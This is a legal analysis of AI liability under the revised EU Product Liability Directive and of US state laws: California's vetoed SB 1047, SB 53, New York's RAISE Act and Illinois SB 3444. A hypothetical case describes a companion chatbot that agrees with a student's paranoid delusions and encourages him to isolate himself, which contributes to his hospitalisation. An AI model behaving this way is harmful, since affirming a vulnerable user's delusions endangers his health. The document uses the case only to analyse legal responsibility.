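Only natural persons can claim, together with those who act for them or take over their rights, such as insurers.

| Loss | Compensation under the revised PLD |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes, including resulting costs such as lost income |
| Psychological harm | Yes, if doctors recognise and certify it |
| Damaged property | Yes, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work; the €500 threshold has gone |
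| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses the data for work, even in part |
| Pain and suffering | Yes, where it results from one of the losses above and national law allows it |
| Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy, discrimination | No |

If an AI agent deletes a family's photographs, the revised PLD covers the loss unless the photographs can be recovered for free, but it does not cover the deletion of a company's customer records. People with excluded losses can still use any other liability law that covers them, since the revised PLD does not change those laws.

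The exclusion of pure economic loss is probably the limit that helps a frontier developer most. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer, and pointed out that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If an agent broke into a manufacturer's network and stopped production for a month, the manufacturer could recover nothing under the revised PLD, however large its loss. If the agent shut down a hospital's equipment, an injured patient could claim but the hospital could not.

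### A companion app built on a licensed model

Suppose a start-up in Berlin launches a companion app in February 2027. The app runs on a newly released model that the start-up licenses from an American frontier developer. A student in Leipzig talks to the app every night for three months. He comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him, and the app agrees and encourages him to avoid his friends. A psychiatrist diagnoses him with a psychotic disorder, and he spends six weeks in hospital and loses his part-time job. Before he fell ill, he had also lost €4,000 on an investment the app recommended.

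The student claims €6,000 in lost wages, €2,000 for therapy and €40,000 for pain and suffering, which German law allows. His health insurer has paid his €25,000 hospital bill and can claim it in his place. The €4,000 is a purely financial loss, so he cannot recover it under these rules. If he had suffered distress without a recognised illness, he would have no claim. The insurer may be the more dangerous opponent, because it has lawyers and may notice the same pattern among other patients.

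The start-up is liable to him as the app's manufacturer, even if it only put its name on an app that another firm made. The developer is also liable if its model was defective and made the app defective. Because the developer is based outside the EU, he can also sue any importer of the model or any authorised representative the developer has appointed in the EU. The app store is harder to sue. If it only connected buyer and seller, he could sue it only if it gave the average consumer the impression that it, or a trader under its control, supplied the app, and then failed for a month to identify a responsible company.

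He has a good reason to sue the start-up and the developer together. Article 9 lets a court order disclosure from a defendant, but leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If he sues only the start-up, he may never see the developer's safety tests. But German courts make the loser pay the winner's legal costs, so adding a second defendant increases what he could owe if he loses.

The student must prove his damage, the defect and the causal link between them. He first presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as his chat history and diagnosis. The court can then order the start-up to disclose the standing instructions it gave the model, and the developer to disclose how the model behaved when testers posed as delusional users. As under the AILD, the order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require them to present the evidence clearly,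 which may mean compiling new documents. The defendants have a corresponding right to evidence from the student, and they will want his medical history.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant withholds the evidence, or if the claimant shows either a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage or an obvious malfunction. The last two grounds do not easily fit a claim about a chatbot that calmly agreed with a user's delusion. Lawyers can dispute whether the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are product safety requirements of this kind, and the chatbot's behaviour does not resemble the preamble's example of a malfunction, an exploding bottle.

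Article 10(4) is more useful to him. If he still faces excessive difficulties after receiving the evidence, because of technical or scientific complexity, he needs to show only that a defect was likely and that it was a likely cause of his illness. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and cases in which a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. He must argue that the difficulties exist, but he doesn't have to prove them. The defendants can still rebut the resulting presumption, for instance with medical evidence that he was falling ill before he installed the app. He is most likely to lose on causation, since the rules make a causal link easier to prove but still require one.

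The start-up cannot avoid liability by blaming the model, because a manufacturer is liable for the components it builds into its product. The developer can avoid liability if the defect is attributable to the design of the app. For example, the start-up may have told the model to agree with users and keep them talking for as long as possible. The developer would call that a design flaw in the app, and the student would reply that a safe model ignores such an instruction when a user is plainly unwell. The records he obtained under Article 9 would be important evidence in this dispute.

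Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, complicates the division of liability between the two companies. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. But "control" includes modifications that the original manufacturer authorises. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service authorises it, so the developer would probably remain liable for the result. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence might also appear to have authorised fine-tuning in advance, though it has much less influence over what others do with the weights.

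Both defendants could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts would judge this defence against the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew, so a developer could not plead ignorance of published research on how chatbots reinforce delusions. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product, knowledge gained after release can also count against it. The defence is stronger for a type of failure that no researcher had described, the kind that most worries people who study frontier models.

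A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a hacker's, does not reduce either company's liability. A court may reduce it if the student was also at fault, for example because he ignored a doctor who told him to delete the app. He has three years to sue from the day he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. His right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if an injury is slow to emerge.

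If the court finds both companies liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the student and his insurer can collect the whole €73,000 from either one. If the start-up pays, it can seek a contribution from the developer under national law. If the start-up is bankrupt, the developer pays everything and has a worthless claim against its former customer. A frontier developer whose model is defective therefore bears the risk that poorly funded companies building on it cannot pay their share.

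The developer can try to protect itself by contract. Article 15 prevents any term from limiting what the student can recover, but it does not stop the developer from requiring its customers to reimburse it. A manufacturer can also agree not to seek recourse against a software supplier. The revised PLD expressly allows this only where the supplier is a small company, but that probably does not prevent large suppliers from getting the same protection, because the provision exists to help small firms and Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. Frontier developers can therefore probably pass much of the cost to their business customers, provided the customers are solvent and have no better supplier.

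### Models that never reach the market

A company is not liable if it proves that it neither placed a product on the market nor put it into service. A developer could use this defence if someone stole an unreleased model. But manufacturers include companies that develop a product for their own use, and "putting into service" means the first commercial use in the Union of a product not yet on the market. A developer that ran an unreleased model for its own business in Dublin might therefore be liable to people the model injured, although product liability usually begins with supply to somebody else. Internal use in California would not count as putting the model into service.

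This gap has become more politically important. According to the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about harm during testing and before commercial deployment. In the same podcast, Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed a renewed European approach to AI liability and the gaps left by the withdrawn AILD.

### The start date and older models

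The revised PLD originally applied to products launched "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to apply to products launched before that date. Neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 7 May, fixed this by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

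A model released in Europe in November 2026 stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2028. The victim would have to reopen the argument about whether software is a product. This protects developers only briefly, since frontier models have short commercial lives.

An update can bring an older product under the new rules only if it is a substantial modification. The law firm Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) refers to "any substantial modification or update", which is too broad if it means every update. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Changes from an AI system's continued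 learning can also qualify. Developers therefore have a reason to describe planned updates in detail in the first risk assessment.

Two questions about timing remain open for AI. The first is whether someone who subscribes in 2027 to a model released in 2026 receives an old product or a new one. The second concerns a new app built on an old model. The app's maker would be under the new rules, but the model's developer could argue that its component was already on the market before the change.

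### National laws in December 2026

By early December 2026, at least four of the 27 member states had passed the necessary law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, lists Hungary (16 December 2025), Lithuania (25 June 2026) and Croatia (7 July 2026). Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 8 October, and Januschewsky reports that the government published it on 27 October. The table updates the survey only for Germany and Austria, so other states may have acted since the summer.

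| Stage reached | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by summer 2026 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Draft law in October 2026 | Austria |
| First steps by summer 2026, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by summer 2026 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

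Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria is almost certain to be late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland must also apply the new rules by 9 December, although it is outside the EU.

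A directive binds governments, and an injured person cannot normally rely on it in a suit against a private company. If a country has not passed a new law, its old one therefore still applies, though judges must interpret it in line with the revised PLD as far as its wording allows. Austria's 1988 act defines a product as a movable physical thing, so a Viennese user of the companion app would have trouble convincing a judge that a cloud service is a product. She could sue for negligence or seek compensation from the Austrian state for losses caused by its delay, but neither would make the developer liable under the new rules. The Commission can also take a late government to the Court of Justice, which can impose a fine.

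Suing the start-up in Berlin would not by itself solve the Viennese user's problem, because EU rules usually apply the product liability law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that national differences will lead claimants to look for a favourable court. That is plausible for differences in procedure, but less so for differences in liability rules.

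Those differences should be small, since Article 3 forbids stricter or more lenient national rules unless the directive expressly permits them. The US-based Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) expects late states to copy most of the text. The main permitted difference is whether manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect. Countries that already deny this defence may continue to do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Countries may also newly deny it for specific categories of product if they justify this in the public interest and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

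Finland will keep its long-standing rule that the development-risk defence is never available, Reed Smith reports. Hungary restricts it for medicines used as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A frontier developer whose model fails in a way that scientists could not have anticipated would be liable in Finland but could escape liability in Germany. Any country could try to add AI to its exceptions, although none of these three has.

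Other variations may be unlawful. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding version of the "excessive difficulties" test, which would help claimants like the student, but the revised PLD does not expressly permit them to change it. Denmark wants to keep its own rule for distributors, who would have to prove that they did not make the product dangerous. Belgium's government accepts that the new disclosure duty goes beyond existing Belgian law, so Belgian claimants may notice the change more than most.

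### Forecasts of the cost

The revised PLD makes it more likely that a harm leads to payment, as the AILD would have done. More harms will also qualify for compensation because the directive covers software and private data, and payments for harm to many people at once can be larger because national liability caps end. The directive does not require any company to buy insurance.

The end of the caps could matter most for a widely used model. In a hypothetical case where one defective version causes serious psychological harm to 3,000 people in Germany and courts award each of them €50,000, the developer would owe €150 million. Germany's old product liability act would have limited that to €85 million. Victims who could prove negligence could already recover the full amount, however, because German negligence law never had such a cap.

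Small losses may also add up. If an update corrupted private files worth €80 to each of a million people, their combined loss would be €80 million. Under the old rules, each claim would have fallen below the €500 threshold, even if the files had counted as property. Few people will sue over €80, but EU law allows consumer organisations to bring one action on behalf of many consumers.

German business groups predicted harm to industry. The DIHK (2025), the national association of chambers of commerce, called the inclusion of software and AI a central risk and feared for German companies' competitiveness and ability to innovate. It asked for the narrowest possible scope and for trade secret safeguards. In *Product liability extended*, the DIHK also expected people to become more willing to sue. In *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen*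 (2026), the industry federation BDI objected to covering software and ending the caps, and warned of abusive lawsuits. It welcomed the government's decision not to add burdens of its own. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the German states, pointed to the financial burden on component makers in particular, which would include a developer licensing its model to others.

More litigation is the most credible of these forecasts, since the new law allows claims that people could not bring before. The fear of abusive lawsuits is less convincing, at least for individual cases in Germany, where claimants must show that their claim is plausible before seeing any documents and must pay the other side's costs if they lose. The effect on innovation is harder to judge. The chambers feared that the law would discourage it, while the European Parliament and Council expected in Recital 3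 that the revision would encourage the use of AI, because companies would know the rules and people would have the same protection whatever the technology. Germany's governing parties presented their law as one of a series of improvements for consumers, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expected the practical effect on apps and other software to emerge only with the first judgments. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The Commission must also report by 9 December 2030 on the costs and benefits of the new rules and on whether companies can still buy product liability insurance.

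## The liability provisions of California's SB 1047 and the veto of September 2024

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, and would have let the state's Attorney General sue those that did not. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No version required insurance or let injured people sue under the bill, though they would have kept any claims they already had under ordinary negligence law.

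### The bill from September 2023 to June 2024

Senator Scott Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, an "intent bill" that outlined a plan so that people could comment before he wrote the full text. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office promised "strong liability" for damage from foreseeable safety risks. Developers would be liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions against malicious use or unintended consequences that threatened public safety. The announcement did not specify who could sue or what a court could order.

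The February bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to models of similar ability. It dealt with "hazardous capabilities", meaning that a model could make any of these much easier:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
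- $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats of comparable severity

Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have such a capability. A developer that could do so certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, the developer needed a written safety plan, suitable cybersecurity and a way to shut the model down, and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained.

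The bill would have required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that a company was breaking these rules. A court could have ordered the company to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It could also have awarded damages to "persons aggrieved" and imposed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, or up to 30% for later violations. The penalty did not depend on harm, so a developer could have owed it for failing to write a safety plan even if its model had hurt nobody.

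*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing on 2 April, treated harm as a condition for damages and shutdown orders as well as for preventive orders such as injunctions and deletion orders. The bill's wording attached that condition only to the preventive orders. By then Wiener had added a safe harbour for honest mistakes. A developer that wrongly judged its model harmless would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

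LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047. The April amendments in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) let the Attorney General decide whether to sue and added punitive damages. In June an Assembly committee removed the exemption for models that developers judged harmless, which it thought made little sense because developers had to claim it before the model existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also records Wiener's promise to restructure the enforcement provisions.

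In every version in the table, only the Attorney General could sue over a dangerous model. Employees could go to court over retaliation for whistleblowing.

| Version | Standard for the developer | Harm or imminent threat needed? | What a court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt a plan giving reasonable assurance of safety | For injunctions and deletion, but not for penalties | Deletion, shutdown, damages, penalty based on development cost |
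| April 2024 | Much the same | The same | The same, plus punitive damages |
| June 2024 | Reasonable assurance, with no exemption | The same | Much the same |
| Final text, August 2024 | Reasonable care | For penalties, but not for injunctions | Injunction, damages, punitive damages, legal fees, penalty based on training compute |

### The August amendments

Wiener announced the last major changes on 15 August, several at Anthropic's request. The bill now required developers to take reasonable care, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defined reasonable care as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. This shifted the standard from how confident a company could be about its model to how the company had behaved. A developer that had tested thoroughly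 but missed a danger nobody could have found would have been safer from liability under the new wording.

The change was incomplete, however. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and that prohibition did not mention reasonable care. A court would probably have considered what the developer could have known when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, but the wording left this open to dispute.

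The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, had objected that developers would have to swear to a level of certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. Even so, the threat fell on executives personally. The final text still required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance, but not under oath.

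The amendments limited the penalties the Attorney General could seek to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could still sue over any violation and ask for an injunction before anyone was hurt. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the amendments as focusing liability on events after they had happened, which is true only of the penalty. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* considerably overstated the change when it reported that Anthropic had got the language about lawsuits by the Attorney General removed. Under the final text, a court could have ordered a developer that never wrote a safety plan to write one and pay the state's legal fees, but the developer would have owed no penalty unless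 the omission led to harm or an imminent threat.

Wiener also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency whose guidance developers of potentially hazardous models would have had to follow under the February bill. The final text required them only to consider guidance from government and standards bodies, which would have left courts to decide more of what counted as careful.

### What the Attorney General could collect

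The final text based the penalty on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if that cost exceeded $100 million. ABC News' *California considers unique safety regulations for AI companies* reported that no model had reached that threshold by July 2024.

| Cost of training compute | Maximum for a first violation (10%) | Maximum for each later violation (30%) | Maximum for three violations |
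|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

The last column assumes that a court would count each breach separately. The bill did not explain how to count them, and one careless release could break several of its rules at once. The base for the penalty was narrower than the February bill's because it left out the cost of data and probably also of experiments before the main training run. But a company that trained on its own chips might have spent less than the market price, so its penalty could have exceeded 10% of what it actually spent on compute.

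Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training compute. In its safety plan, it promises that outside experts will test each new model's ability to attack power grids, a test that takes three weeks. After a competitor announces a launch, the developer releases its model without the test. Criminals then use the model to shut down a regional grid, causing $600 million of damage, and a woman who depends on a ventilator at home dies.

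The bill required developers to carry out their safety plans as written, and the Attorney General could sue those that did not. The penalty could reach $100 million and would go to a state enforcement fund, not to the victims. The Attorney General could also claim damages, but the final text no longer specified whose losses these would cover. Punitive damages would require proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and skipping a test required by the plan might not be enough to prove any of these.

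The threat of these payments might not have persuaded the developer to wait. If the model earned $5 million a day, as in the earlier example, skipping the test would be worth up to $105 million. With a 2% chance of a disaster followed by a successful lawsuit, the expected penalty would be $2 million and the expected damages at most $12 million. An injunction would have been more effective, because a court could have blocked the release until the experts had finished. But the Attorney General would first have had to learn about the missing test, perhaps from a whistleblower, since the annual audit might have come too late.

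Two other provisions would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. A developer could not have used its contracts to make customers take on its liability for breaking the law in exchange for access to its model, whereas under the revised PLD it can probably demand reimbursement from business customers. Courts would also have had to disregard corporate boundaries if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. For example, a developer could not have put a dangerous model in a subsidiary with no assets to limit its liability. This rule would not have helped if the whole corporate group could not pay.

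### The safety plan as evidence for victims

The dead woman's family could not have sued under SB 1047, but it could have sued for negligence under section 1714 of California's Civil Code. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed this section as existing law, and the bill would not have changed it. Developers would have owed the family the same basic duty as before, but the family would have had better evidence.

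Under the final text, a safety plan had to set out procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer would therefore have put in writing, before any accident, what it considered careful. If it had promised to run a particular test, it would have had difficulty convincing a jury that the test was too burdensome. It would also have had difficulty calling a critical harm unforeseeable, because its annual statement to the Attorney General had to assess the critical harms the model might cause.

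The family's lawyers could also have used the developer's test results, which the bill required it to keep in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and, from 2026, an outside auditor's report of any failure to comply. The public would have seen only redacted versions of the plan and the audit, and the full versions were exempt from the state's public records law. That exemption would not normally stop a plaintiff from obtaining them through pre-trial discovery. The lawyers could have compared the developer's published plan with those of its competitors as well.

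California courts can presume negligence when a defendant has broken a safety statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent. This presumption would have added little where the bill only repeated the duty to take reasonable care. But the duty to carry out the plan as written was specific, and the developer plainly broke it. The family might therefore have persuaded the court to presume negligence, leaving the developer to justify skipping the test. The family would still have had to prove that skipping it caused the blackout.

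A good plan could also have protected a developer that followed it. The bill would have required courts to consider four factors, none of them conclusive, when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the plan's quality, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated risks. The February bill had included a similar list for model jury instructions in "actions brought by individuals injured" by a covered model. Wiener evidently expected private lawsuits from the start, although his bill never created a new right to bring them.

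Because a broken promise could have become evidence, companies would have had some reason to promise little. Comparison with competitors' plans would have discouraged this, but only weakly if every company wrote a modest plan. Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks would have mattered less under SB 1047, because the bill would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause critical harm and to keep the results.

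### The arguments over liability

Technology companies, investors and researchers argued that the bill wrongly made developers responsible for anticipating harm that users might cause, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. They warned that developers would become less willing to share their models. GovTech named Google, Meta and the start-up investor Y Combinator among the opponents. CalChamber told the Assembly's privacy committee that liability should rest with the user who intended harm instead of "automatically defaulting" to a developer that could not foresee every misuse.

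The final text would have made developers liable only if the Attorney General proved a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm caused by other software if the model had not materially contributed. Opponents were right that developers would have been liable for some crimes committed by their users. Wiener intended this, and negligence law sometimes imposes similar liability when the crime was foreseeable.

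Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" and many inconceivable ones. But the bill was about catastrophes, and the Future of Life Institute, which supported it, called the $500 million threshold "remarkably high". The Senate committee replied that industry leaders had themselves warned of such risks, and that seven leading AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already promised the White House similar safeguards. The committee thus answered the charge that the precautions were fanciful, but it did not fully answer the objection to liability, because those promises were voluntary, while a company that violated the bill could owe the state 10% of its training costs.

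Open-source developers had a stronger case, because they can't control what others do with published weights. The June version made the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, almost a third of the computing power that brought a new model under the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, is enough to start changing a model's behaviour.

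The amendments met part of this objection. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, and reasonable care does not require a guarantee against harm. Read literally, the final text also covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded the cheap fine-tuning that worried the committee. That limit looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might still have held that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm.

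The remaining disagreement was about models that could help cause a catastrophe and whose safeguards anyone could cheaply remove. A court might have found that publishing the weights of such a model was itself unreasonable. Many of the bill's supporters would have welcomed that ruling, but it would have effectively barred open-source developers from publishing their most capable models, whatever precautions they took.

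Anthropic's main concern was how and when the state could act. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Fortune (2024) reported that the company still worried about overly broad enforcement and expansive reporting requirements. It had some reason to worry, because the final text let the Attorney General seek an injunction over any violation, however small.

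The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that had admired the original bill, drew the opposite conclusion. It argued in Tech Policy Press that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". The amendments had removed the specialist agency and the penalties for harmless violations, and the Attorney General's office would have had to judge frontier safety plans without the agency's help. But the coalition underrated the state's remaining power to go to court before a disaster, whereas a negligence suit normally has to wait until someone has been harmed.

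OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter that called for federal rules instead. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any provision of the bill (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). If so, OpenAI made no specific argument there against the liability terms. A preference for federal law is still a coherent objection, but Congress had passed no comparable law, and SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

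An interviewer for Semafor asked Wiener why the bill was necessary if companies already limited their models for fear of being sued. Wiener answered that nobody outside the companies knew exactly what they were doing, that some took safety less seriously than others, and that the state needed a standard. The last point was incomplete, because negligence law already supplied a standard of care. The bill would have added requirements that companies write down their precautions, test their models and submit to audits before anyone was hurt.

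### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. These totals appear in the legislative record and the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener's press releases, issued as the votes took place, gave the August votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Eight of California's members of Congress had already urged Newsom to veto the bill, calling it premature and too concerned with hypothetical risks.

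Newsom did not give liability as a reason for the veto. In his veto message, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in full in his newsletter, thezvi, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

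In his veto message, Newsom endorsed the general idea of holding companies responsible for harm. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He did not criticise the bill's provisions on penalties, damages or the duty of reasonable care.

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. He argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill covering more models, and that the governor had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" on smaller companies. He suspected that the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. He is probably right that Newsom would not have signed a broader bill of the same kind. But Newsom also objected to regulating models instead of their uses, and he could have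 sincerely held that view. The liability provisions may have influenced him because companies lobbied against them, though his veto message gives no evidence of that.

If Newsom had signed the bill, its penalties for harm and imminent threats and its annual audit requirement would have taken effect on 1 January 2026. Developers would have had to pay for the audits even if the Attorney General never sued anyone. Instead, Newsom asked three academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop new safeguards, and Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025.

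## State bills on AI liability after the veto, 2025 and 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law for frontier developers. All three laws require the largest companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. None gives victims a right to sue or includes the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Legislators also proposed bills on liability itself, some of which would have made developers liable more often and others of which would have protected them from liability, but most failed.

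### SB 53 in California

Scott Wiener's SB 53 began in 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener added safety rules for developers that summer, but late amendments weakened them. A committee of the California State Assembly listed the changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener told a hearing that the Attorney General would also lose the power to issue regulations, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. The San Francisco Public Press reported that another late change removed outside audits, and that nobody in the Capitol had taken credit for the edits.

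Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted law, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for each of these violations:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance
- failing to report a critical safety incident
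- failing to follow its own published safety framework

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A developer is "large" if its group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty section does not cover them.

Under SB 53, a developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish its documents, follow its framework or report an accident, even if nobody has been hurt. The final text of SB 1047 allowed penalties only for harm or an imminent threat. A developer that met all three requirements would owe the state no penalty under SB 53, however many people died. The San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life, but SB 53 does not fine companies for causing deaths.

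Suppose the developer in the SB 1047 example, which skipped a promised three-week test to keep up with a competitor, did the same under SB 53. It would have broken its own framework and could owe $1 million, compared with up to $100 million under the vetoed bill. Since an early release was worth up to $105 million to the developer, it would lose less by paying the penalty than by running the test, even if it were certain of being caught.

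Victims keep any claims they already had, because SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law. A published framework could also help them prove negligence, as SB 1047's safety plans would have done. But SB 1047 required a plan that satisfied the duty of reasonable care, while SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach to ten topics. SB 53 then penalises the developer for departing from that description, which strengthens the incentive to promise little. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create a legal duty.

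### The RAISE Act in New York

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, it would have required outside audits and prohibited companies from deploying a model that could cause "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That prohibition resembled the one in SB 1047. A court could have found a company in breach for deploying a model that was too dangerous, even if the company's paperwork was in order.

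Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the June text and replaced it with a version that omitted the prohibition and the audits.

The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90% from those in the bill passed in June. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a first violation would cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), a copy of the earlier penalty section, includes the $10 million maximum, and the enacted text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), confirms the new figures. When the sponsors announced in *Landmark AI Safety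 Bill Signed Into Law* that the law "increases fines" to $3 million for repeat violations, they were comparing it with California's law, not with the bill passed in June.

The Attorney General brings these cases, and the Act expressly does not create a private right of action. One clause preserves developers' ability to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. They could have argued this anyway, but the clause stops plaintiffs from claiming that the Act made developers solely responsible. New York also added an office in its financial services department, which will supervise the companies and charge them for its running costs.

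### The Illinois liability shield

In Illinois, the debate was about a bill to reduce liability, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on 4 February 2026. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a human did it.

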